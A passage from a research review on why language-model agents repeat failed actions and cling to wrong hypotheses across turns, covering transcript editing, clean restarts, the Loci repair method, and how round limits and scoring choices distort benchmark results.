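The tendency to copy appears to come from a model's first training, in which it learns to continue text. Gumaan tested OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model, at five successive stages of its development. The earliest version already became more likely to repeat a failed move, and later training on people's preferences between answers removed most of the effect. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) offers a compatible account, in which models learn well from examples in their input and an agent imitates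 its own earlier replies because they look like examples. An analysis of which parts of the transcript the models drew on when writing supports this.

### Tests on larger models

In the August study, the effects were milder in larger models within the same family. A straight line through the results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on that figure because leaving out one model can move it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

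In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, though with a different measure. They gave eleven reasoning models a problem and a wrong solution, and asked them to check the solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from a few of the stronger open models. The averages below cover 60 problems from four mathematics competitions and weight each competition equally.

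| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The open models lost between 14 and 33 points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three, which could be due to chance on so few problems.

Cheng and colleagues tested the first explanation by stating in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warning the model not to copy it. Scores still fell substantially on most tasks. They also looked at the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one attempt into another. Even after the warning, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than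 attempts made without a draft were. The models evidently reused parts of a solution they had been told was wrong.

When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged for itself that the draft was wrong, it still did much worse than without a draft. Two Nemotron models recovered in such runs and sometimes did better than without a draft. Runs with a correct judgment may be easier than the others, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's losses more striking. For this model at least, failing to notice the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

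Most of these drafts came from other models, but in one experiment GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own latest answer. Its accuracy declined over the rounds, while a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate. Part of the decline may have come from the model abandoning correct answers.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in commercial models. When the transcript contained wrong answers presented as the model's own, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 geometry problems fell by 37% on average. Nobody told the models that the answers were wrong, so the result shows how earlier answers affect a model when no feedback contradicts them. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 3 points in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where the prompt asked it to check the draft. That request may explain the smaller drop,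 but the problems were also different, and Nam and colleagues limited how long the model could think.

With smaller models, Nam and colleagues varied the number of times the same wrong answer appeared. They used four-option science questions and picked the wrong answer at random, so it was not one the model particularly favoured. When Gemma 2 9B then answered wrongly, it chose the repeated answer 70% of the time after two copies, 90% after five and 99% after ten. If the copies had no influence, it would choose that answer about a third of the time. An agent that fails in the same way for several rounds adds such copies to its own transcript.

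Thinking before answering may help in some tasks but not in others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes in long sequences of steps when their transcripts already contained some. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were unaffected. Yet Qwen3-32B lost 16 points in the experiment with wrong drafts. This may be because a wrong solution to the same problem contains steps that the model can reuse, while an old mistake in a long sequence mainly serves as a bad example.

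### Editing the transcript

If old words cause the harm, a harness can remove them, replace them or stop the model from writing them again. Gumaan compared several such remedies by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Records the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
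| Also has an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 33% | 16% |
| Blocks calls that have already failed | 42% | 8% |
| Describes the failure and blocks the call | 33% | 7% |
| Deletes the attempt and starts clean | 33% | 80% |

The software that runs the tools generates the description based on the kind of error that occurred. For example, the description might state that the first attempt used a badly formatted argument and that the model should not repeat it. Blocking happens while the model is writing. If the text so far matches all but the last piece of a failed call, the software prevents the model from writing that piece.

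Describing and blocking both reduced repetition, but neither helped the model solve more tasks. In one task, the model had to save a converted distance in a file, and it wrote the same faulty call five times. With blocking, it wrote the call once and then added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument, which failed every time. The instruction not to repeat raised the number of solved tasks without clearly changing repetition, and in the main experiment it left the probability of the failed call almost unchanged. Gumaan doesn't know why the instruction helped. These results come from one very small model and 24 tasks, each worth about four percentage points, so only the largest differences in the table mean much.

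In the games, too, blocking nearly eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79%, because the models replaced one illegal move with another. When Jiang and colleagues discarded answers that stronger models had already tried, the models' scores rose but still fell short. Repetition is often a sign that the model has no better idea, and preventing repetition alone can't give it one.

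For longer pieces of work, the harness can have the model clean up the old attempt. When Cheng and colleagues tried this with graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47% without a draft and 27% with a wrong one. Asking the model to rewrite the draft first raised the score to 33%, and asking it to keep only the correct and useful steps raised it to 44%. The second method worked better, probably because the model first made a plan without seeing the draft, so part of its work was independent of the draft.

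Training can also reduce the influence of earlier mistakes. Cheng and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B to solve a problem from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On problems from one competition, its score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. However, the model became worse at using correct drafts. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The models learned to ignore the mistakes but often did not get better at correcting their own answers over several rounds, which also requires being able to solve the problem.

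Editing the transcript also helps to explain the losses that Laban and colleagues measured when users revealed an instruction in pieces. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced most failures in such conversations to the model's previous replies, which its final answer usually resembled closely. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced the model's replies with neutral text. Results improved by almost exactly the same amount whether the new text was short or as long as the original. The harm therefore came from the content of the old replies, and the length of the transcript mattered little. The benefit varied between models, tasks and rounds, which is a reason not to delete every earlier reply.

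### When a clean restart works

In the office tasks, deleting the failed attempt and starting again produced by far the most repetition. Deletion restores the exact transcript that led to the failure, so a model that always chooses the most likely text will write the same thing again. Gumaan concludes that, to avoid repetition, the transcript must differ from the one before the failure by something other than the failed action.

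Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, published in May, recommends the opposite. Yang models a task as a chain of T steps that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability e₀. After a failure, the old attempt contaminates the transcript and raises this probability to e₁. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is therefore

first attempt: p₀ = (1 − e₀)^T

later attempts: p₁ = (1 − e₁)^T

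and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

same transcript: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

clean restarts: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

Clean restarts always do better in this model because p₁ is smaller than p₀. But this result follows directly from the model's assumptions that a failed attempt makes the next one worse and that every clean attempt is an independent chance.

Yang's evidence comes from coding agents that try to fix real software bugs. The first agent in the table made three consecutive attempts, and Yang treats them as sharing a transcript. The other two agents started afresh on each attempt.

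| Agent | Attempts | Solved at first attempt | Solved within all attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 3, same transcript | 76.1% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 5, fresh | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 5, fresh | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

Verdent's result is 17.4 points below the figure for independent attempts. Yang's model reproduces it only if later attempts succeed just 11.3% of the time. For a task with eight steps, this means the failure rate per step rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%. The model then matches the data almost perfectly, which is expected because Yang chose p₀ to match one of the two figures and p₁ to match the other.

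The other two rows undermine the explanation, because those agents had no failed attempts in their transcripts yet fell 35 to 37 points short of the figure for independent attempts. They probably fell short because some bugs are much harder than others. An agent that always fixes three quarters of the bugs and never fixes the rest would solve 75% at the first attempt and still 75% after three, while the formula for independent attempts predicts 98%. That gap arises without any contamination, and differences in difficulty could account for Verdent's whole shortfall too. Yang acknowledges that the model leaves out such differences.

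Whether a clean restart helps depends largely on how much the model's attempts vary. If the model samples with some randomness and takes a particular wrong approach 70% of the time, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three fresh attempts will avoid it. If it takes that approach 99% of the time, the chance is only 3%, and with greedy decoding it is zero. A restart therefore suits a task that the model can usually do but failed because of an unlucky early choice. When the model strongly favours a particular mistake, some record of the failure is more useful.

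A restart can also carry over what the model has learned since the first attempt. The fresh conversations that worked so well for Laban and colleagues left out the model's old answers, but they also included all the details the user had revealed over many rounds. The model therefore started with much more information than the original first message contained, and had no reason to make the same early guess.

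### Finding the round that went wrong

A restart throws away correct information along with the mistake. The alternative is to find the round where the mistake began and repair only that. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) distinguishes the conversation from the assistant's working state, which holds its interpretation of what the user said. If a user asks for a flight after 6 p.m. and the assistant notes "before 6 p.m.", the note is wrong even though the conversation is correct. Every later search that relies on the note will leave out the right flight. Neither rewording the latest error message nor deleting old messages will help if the note remains.

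Their method, Loci, estimates which notes are false. Suppose an assistant is guessing an animal and has noted that it is a mammal, can't fly and isn't a pet. It guesses "wolf", and the user says no. The candidates remaining on its list are bat, dog and eagle. Each contradicts at least one note, so at least one note must be wrong. If each note has a 90% chance of being right and the candidates were equally likely at the start, Loci weights each candidate by multiplying together 0.9 for every note it fits and 0.1 for every note it contradicts.

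| Candidate | Notes it contradicts | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | Can't fly | 0.081 | 47% |
| Dog | Isn't a pet | 0.081 | 47% |
| Eagle | Is a mammal, can't fly | 0.009 | 5% |

The probability that a note is false is the total probability of the candidates it rules out. "Can't fly" rules out the bat and the eagle, so it has a 53% chance of being false. The chance is 47% for "isn't a pet" and only 5% for "is a mammal". Loci then deletes the note most likely to be false if its probability of being false is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise leaves it alone.

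Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games about animals, food, objects and places, in which Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and sometimes misread the answers. They counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses were needed after the first wrong guess.

| Method | Average further interactions |
|---|---|
| Start again, remembering only the rejected guess | 41.8 |
| Check the notes with the user, latest first | 20.2 |
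| Check the notes in the order Loci suggests | 12.0 |
| Let Loci decide whether to delete, check or keep | 8.1 |

Starting again took a lot of extra work because the assistant had to ask for everything a second time and could misread the answers again. In another test, the assistant had to collect a user's requirements for bookings such as hotels. It could recover each requirement with one reliable question, and a restart needed 3.2 further interactions on average, against 2.6 for Loci. Deleting suspicious notes without checking them worked better than both. An assistant gains less from careful repair when lost information is easier to recover.

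Llama 3.1 8B was also asked to identify its own misreadings. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions on average with the order that Loci suggested than with the model's own order. The misunderstanding that produced a false note may also prevent the model from recognising later that the note is false, although a stronger model might do better than this old and small one.

Loci assumes that the user doesn't change their mind, and the experiments assume that every check gives a correct answer. Loci also needs a complete list of what the user might want. Such a list is possible for animals or hotel requirements, but a programmer looking for an unknown bug can rarely list every possible cause. An agent doing that work would first have to generate the hypotheses that Loci is given.

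## How the limit on rounds changes the result

Every evaluation has a round limit, after which it stops and counts an unsolved task as failed. If the limit is low, a model that needs more rounds to drop a wrong hypothesis gets the same result as one that would never drop it.

Suppose two groups of models all start with a wrong hypothesis, and any model that drops it adopts the right one. In group A, every model has a 10% chance of dropping it in each round. In group B, half the models never drop it and the other half have a 29% chance per round. After n rounds, the share that has recovered is

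group A: 1 − 0.9^n

group B: ½ × (1 − 0.71^n)

| Round limit | Group A recovered | Group B recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 32% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 65% | 48% |
| 15 | 79% | 50% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% |

With a limit of three rounds, group B looks better. With five, both groups score 41%. By round 30, nearly all of group A has recovered, while half of group B is still wrong. The five-round score therefore doesn't show that group A is slow and half of group B is stuck.

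Results for each separate round give a little more information. In group A, 10% of the models that are still wrong recover in each round. In group B, that rate falls from 14.5% in the first round to about 6% in the fifth, because most of the models that can recover have already done so. But with 100 models in each group, six or seven recover in the fifth round in group A and four in group B, a difference that chance could easily produce.

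### The case for stopping at 15 rounds

*MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 40 kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty and stops every run after 15 rounds. In one puzzle, the model has to find the impostors in a group of players by asking about three players at a time. In another, it steers through a maze without knowing whether someone has reversed the controls. Li and colleagues give three main reasons for the limit: they see efficient reasoning as a sign of intelligence, scores on many tasks level off at about round 10, and longer conversations often exceed the amount of text that a model can take in. They also mention cost, and acknowledge that the limit may disadvantage models that need more rounds to reach a solution.

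Efficiency is reasonable to measure, but a score that rewards it can't also show whether a model would eventually have recovered. The published scores average the results at limits of 5, 10 and 15 rounds, so they reward speed even within the 15 rounds. For example, a model that solves 50% of the puzzles by round 5 and no more after that gets the same score, 50%, as one that solves 20% by round 5, 50% by round 10 and 80% by round 15. (ARC-AGI-3 also rewards speed, by counting actions.) OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average score in the study but no clear lead at five rounds, and it improved most as the limit rose, so the averaged scores probably understate its lead at 15 rounds.

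The claim that scores level off near round 10 doesn't hold for o3-mini on every task. When it solved medium-difficulty puzzles about fixed hidden information, it took 10.2 rounds on average. When it solved easy puzzles whose hidden answer changes during the game, it took 10.5. Averages above 10 mean that some of its solutions came after round 10, and probably many did, since the limit was 15 rounds.

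Even if results really do level off, that doesn't show that the remaining models are stuck. For example, half the tasks in a test might be easy, with a 40% chance of success in each round, and half might be hard, with a 5% chance.

| Rounds | Tasks solved | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | – |
| 10 | 70% | 12 points |
| 15 | 77% | 7 points |
| 30 | 89% | 12 points, over 15 rounds |

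The models' chance of solving a given task is the same in every round. The success rate among unsolved tasks still falls, from 22.5% in the first round to under 6% in the tenth, because the easy tasks drop out early and the later rounds contain mostly hard ones. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the models are becoming more stubborn. Someone who stopped at round 15 would see the curve flattening and might conclude that further rounds were nearly useless.

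Text length is a stronger reason for a lower limit. If a conversation exceeds the model's context window, the model may fail because it no longer has the start of the task, and a lower limit avoids counting that failure as persistence with a wrong hypothesis. But the right limit then depends on the model and the harness. A harness that summarises old rounds, as the model providers' harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 do, can allow many more rounds.

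Li and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. In some, the model settled on a wrong hypothesis too early. For instance, it found out whether the maze's up and down controls were reversed but assumed that left and right were normal. Li and colleagues don't report how many runs had this problem, and a run that ends at round 15 can't show whether the model would have questioned the assumption by round 20.

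*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) sets a different limit for each task, from 11 to 40 rounds. In its word game, the secret word comes from a list of 40 and the model has 40 guesses, so a model that tried each word once would always find it. In its circuit puzzle, the model can run 18 tests before it must answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used all 18 in every run and GPT-4o nearly always did, so the results can't show whether either would have succeeded with more tests. The results table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of only 10.5 rounds on this puzzle, but the text gives 18.85, which would put it close to the limit as well.

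### More rounds and more attempts

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varies the limit on rounds in tests with 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, electronic circuits and short programs. The model chooses inputs and sees what the system does with them. After the last round, it has to predict the system's output for new inputs.

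The study labels each setting with the number of exploration rounds and the number of attempts at each test question. In 10@1, the model has ten rounds and then one attempt, while in 20@2 it has 20 rounds and then two attempts. The main experiments compare these two settings, and a smaller one adds 5@1 and 30@2. The settings with more than ten rounds also allow two attempts instead of one, so a higher score could come from the extra rounds or the extra attempt.

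The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the calculated score if the only change to 10@1 were a second attempt, independent of the first and equally likely to succeed. For a 10@1 score of p, this is 1 − (1 − p)².

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5@1 | 10@1 | 30@2 | 10@1 with a second attempt (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy circuits | 30% | 62% | 88% | 86% |
| Hard circuits | 17% | 37% | 58% | 60% |
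| Easy ciphers | 24% | 31% | 56% | 52% |
| Hard ciphers | 11% | 8% | 3% | 16% |

Accuracy on circuits roughly doubled between 5@1 and 10@1, which differ only in the number of rounds. This is good evidence that five rounds were too few. The rise from 10@1 to 30@2 is much harder to interpret, because in three of the four rows the second attempt alone could account for nearly all of it.

The second attempt probably accounts for less than that, because a model that has misunderstood a cipher is likely to get the same question wrong twice. Across all 19 models in the main experiment, moving from 10@1 to 20@2 barely improved accuracy on ciphers, even though it added a second attempt. A 30@1 setting would have separated the effect of extra rounds from that of extra attempts.

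Yin and colleagues highlight Gemini 2.5 Pro's late jump on easy ciphers, from 31% to 56%, which they compare to an "aha moment" and leave for others to explain. If the extra rounds caused it, a test that stopped at ten rounds would have made the model look stuck on ciphers that it could solve with more. But the jump rests on little data. Each cipher has eight test questions, and the percentages correspond to 11 easy ciphers, so the gain amounts to 22 questions. Solving three more ciphers would be enough to produce it. On the hard ciphers, the model's score fell from eight correct answers to two as the number of rounds rose. The results for OpenAI's models don't settle the matter, because the same 30@2 scores are listed under o3 in one table and under o4-mini in another.

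A limit can also be too low for anyone to succeed reliably. Yin and colleagues estimate that identifying a circuit that adds numbers from ten input wires takes 11 to 14 well-chosen tests, which is more than the ten rounds of their basic setting, so a failure there is weak evidence about persistence. For a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, they estimate two or three tests, and people needed about three. Yet o3 answered only 15% of the questions about hard ciphers correctly after ten rounds. Ten rounds were more than enough by these estimates, so the failures must come from how o3 chose its tests or reasoned about the results.

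In another of their experiments, three models had to choose all their tests before seeing any results. They did about as well on circuits and ciphers as when they saw each result immediately, so early results evidently didn't help them choose better tests later. When accuracy rises with the number of rounds, part of the gain may therefore come from the model having more data rather than from using feedback to correct itself.

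### The same amount of text in more messages

More rounds usually allow a model to write and read more text, which could help even if the extra feedback doesn't. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of more rounds from the effect of more text by fixing the total amount of text. Two copies of a model play cooperative games in which each has information the other can't see. In one, each player sees a position from the same chess match, and together they have to work out which came first. In another, one player describes a picture and the other has to find it in a set of six.

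Each player may write 128 tokens in all. The experimenters divide this allowance among two, four, eight or 16 messages in total:

| Messages in total | Messages per player | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 |

The players should never do worse with more messages, because they could split their long messages into shorter ones and ignore the breaks. They should often do better, because each can respond to the other, for example by asking about a doubtful point or correcting a misunderstanding.

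Models allowed more rounds did no better in most cases, and in the picture games every model did worse. On questions about a pair of images, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking fell from 61.5% with two messages to 58.8% with 16. Without thinking, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may partly replace private reasoning. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends overall.

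The players' main problem in the picture games was stopping too soon. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could use 16 messages, it used fewer than four on average before choosing a picture, and raising the limit can't help a model that answers long before reaching it. With so few messages, the players also wrote less text in total, even though the design equalised how much they were allowed to write.

In one game, each player has a list of people with details such as their employer and favourite musician, and the players have to find the one person on both lists. Scores rose steeply with the number of messages, mainly because the extra messages gave the players more guesses. The players were mostly naming one person at a time until they found a match. Eisenstein and colleagues compared them with a simple program that names people at random without repeating any. The program's score rose in much the same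 way, and with 16 messages it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the experimenters also varied the amount of text and the number of messages separately. Performance did not consistently improve on the picture games or the questions about images, even when more messages meant more text. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved at chess, where more text allows a fuller description of the board.

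### When the ranking changes with the limit

Extra rounds can also make results worse. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as therapists did worse in longer conversations. If two systems gain or lose at different rates, which one scores higher depends on the limit.

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) reports an apparent example. One model, the actor, attempts a problem. A second and usually stronger model, the critic, criticises each step of the solution, and the actor tries again. Chen ran the experiment with limits of one, two, three and four rounds. Two of the systems used the same actor, GPT-OSS-20B, and differed only in the critic.

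| Critic | Science (GPQA), 3 rounds | Science, 4 rounds | Mathematics (AIME 2025), 3 rounds | Mathematics, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.2% | 67.7% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.2% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

In science, the Gemma critic does better than the other system when the limit is three rounds, but worse when it is four. In mathematics, the Gemma critic goes from behind to ahead as the limit rises.

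Noise could easily explain both swaps, because every figure comes from a single run. The science test has 198 questions, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the larger of the two gaps is 4.5 points. The mathematics test has only 30 questions, so the margin of error is about 17 points, or five answers. The Gemma system goes from one correct answer behind to two ahead. GPT-OSS-20B scored 71.5% on the science questions with no critic, and all four science scores in the table are within four points of that, so the critics may have made no difference on that test.

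The study also shows why the limit should be fixed before the results are known. Chen uses each system's best score from the four limits as its result. If four scores vary only by chance, the highest will on average be about one standard error above the true value. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on the science questions working alone and 94.9% at its best limit, a reported gain of 2.1 points, while one standard error is 1.8 points. The scores probably vary less than this estimate assumes, since each run uses the same questions, but choosing the best limit afterwards could still account for much of the gain.

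Some gains in mathematics are far too large to be noise. A single round of criticism raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 26.7% to 63.3%. But the starting score is doubtful, because the same model scored 88.9% when it answered each question five times and the most common answer counted. If each attempt had a 26.7% chance of being right, at least one of the five would be right only 79% of the time, and voting could not score higher than that. The 26.7% was probably measured under less favourable conditions, so the improvement is weak evidence of how fast criticism corrects mistakes.

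### Averages that leave out the failures

Researchers often report how many rounds a model needed when it succeeded. In the opening example, with a limit of 30, recoveries take 8.7 rounds on average in group A and 3.4 in group B. Half of group B never recovers, but the group looks more than twice as fast because the average leaves out the models that are stuck.

The average number of rounds to success also depends on the limit. With a limit of five rounds, group A's average is 2.8, because the evaluation ends before any of the slower recoveries can happen. In the number game, GPT-4o averaged 0.0 rounds to success under a 45-round limit, because all its successes came on the first guess.

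Li and colleagues report such averages too. Counting only the hard puzzles each model solved, o3-mini averaged 9.0 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 6.9 and QwQ-32B 5.9. A model that solves more of the slow puzzles will have a higher average even if it is as fast on the rest. So they also compared the models on puzzles that all three had solved, and o3-mini was still the slowest. This comparison is fairer, but it drops the puzzles that only one model could solve, which may be the ones where persistence matters most.

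The median is a better summary when it includes every run. Half of group A has recovered by round 7. Group B never reaches half, and a report can include that result without inventing a number for the models that failed.

Counting failed runs also causes a problem, because they often continue until the limit. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this in *AJ-Bench* when they collected records of agents' work to test how well other agents could grade it. Successful runs typically had fewer steps than failed ones, so a grader could have done well just by looking at the length. For the office tasks, the researchers deliberately chose some long successes and short failures. The runs they drew on also had different limits, from 15 steps for Claude Sonnet 4 to 100 for one of the Qwen models, so the average length of all the runs would partly reflect those limits.

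A short run can also mean failure. In Badola and colleagues' word-guessing game, a model finishes early by finding the word. In another of their games, players take turns naming words that begin with the last letter of the previous word, and a model that breaks a rule loses at once. GPT-4o averaged 12.9 rounds in the first game and 5.1 in the second, but these averages mean little without separating successes from failures.

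### Any correct answer or the last one

Evaluations also differ in which answer they count. In the number game, a model got credit for naming the right rule in any round, whereas in Chen's experiments only the last answer counted. Raising the limit can lower the score only when the last answer is the one that counts. Accuracy dropped at some point as the limit rose in nine of Chen's 12 pairings of actor and critic.

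A model that picks one of four options at random in every round has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten rounds, but only a 25% chance of being right in the last round. A score that counts a correct answer in any round would make this model look very good at abandoning wrong answers, although it has learned nothing from the feedback.

Counting a run as a success if any of its answers is correct is less misleading when there are many possible answers. In the impostor puzzle, a wrong answer doesn't end the run, so the model can keep guessing. The easy version has six players, two to four of whom are impostors, so there are 50 possible answers. A model that asked no questions and tried 15 different answers would succeed 30% of the time. With 12 players there are 3,498 possible answers, and the same strategy would succeed less than once in 200 runs.

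Counting only the last answer has a different drawback, because it combines failures to correct wrong answers with losses of right ones. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on the science questions without a critic and 87.9% after one round of criticism. Some of that drop may be noise, but a critic can also talk the actor out of a correct answer, which is yielding rather than persistence. Reporting both the last-answer score and the score that counts a correct answer in any round separates the two problems, because the difference between the scores is the share of runs in which the model had the right answer and lost it.

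### Models that know the limit

A limit on rounds can change what a model does even before the model reaches it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that players sometimes failed to give an answer by the last message. Reminders in the last two messages solved this, and throughout the game the players also saw how many messages were left. Without the reminders, some runs would have counted as failures even if the player had worked out the answer.

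The last reminder also rules out further questions and requires an answer. A model that is still uncertain about its hypothesis has to give it anyway, so its reply looks the same as one from a model that was never uncertain. Asking for a confidence level with the final answer would help distinguish the two cases, to the extent that the model's stated confidence is reliable.

If the model knows the limit, each limit has to be tested with separate runs, because the model may use its early rounds differently depending on how many it has. A model with 16 messages may spend the first four on background, while one with only four has to get to the point. If the model doesn't know the limit and the harness treats every round alike, a single 30-round run also shows what the result would have been with a limit of 5, 10 or 15.

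### What to report

The most useful measure of persistence is the share of runs in which the model still holds its wrong hypothesis after each round. The denominator in every round should be all the runs in which the first hypothesis was wrong. It also helps to show what happened in the runs where the model abandoned that hypothesis. The table uses invented figures for 100 runs that began with a wrong hypothesis.

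| After round | Still holds the first wrong hypothesis | Holds another wrong one | Holds the right one | Found the right one, then lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 22 | 27 | 3 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 30 | 31 | 9 | 53 | 7 |

The success score alone would be 27%, 40% and 53%. The fuller table also shows that about 30 runs are probably stuck, since its first column hardly changes after round 10. Most of the later progress comes from runs that had already dropped their first hypothesis and needed more rounds to find a better one. A higher limit would help those runs, but the stuck ones need a different fix, such as a change to the transcript.

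To fill in such a table, experimenters need the model's hypothesis in every round. They can, for example, have the model write down its current rule, as in the number game and Eleusis. If the model might state one hypothesis and act on another, the table should record its actions in a separate column.

Some runs end early for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, such as a spending cap or a limit on conversation length, and nobody knows whether the model would have recovered. Counting these runs as stuck exaggerates how often models persist with wrong hypotheses, but leaving them out may understate it, because long and expensive runs are more likely to be failing ones. It is safest to report how many such runs there were and to show the result both ways.

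Comparisons between limits also need the same tasks and the same number of answer attempts at each limit, with enough repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. A test with short runs can cost more in total than one with long runs because it needs more models, even though cost is the usual objection to long runs. In the opening example, groups A and B can't be distinguished by their scores after five rounds, however many models are tested. With a limit of ten rounds, each group would need about 130 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 15 rounds it would need about 40, and with 30 about a dozen. Each group would therefore run for at most 1,300 rounds in the ten-round test, 600 in the 15-round test and 360 in the 30-round test. Later rounds cost more because the model has to process a longer transcript, but even if the cost of a round grows in proportion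 to its number, the ten-round test is the most expensive.
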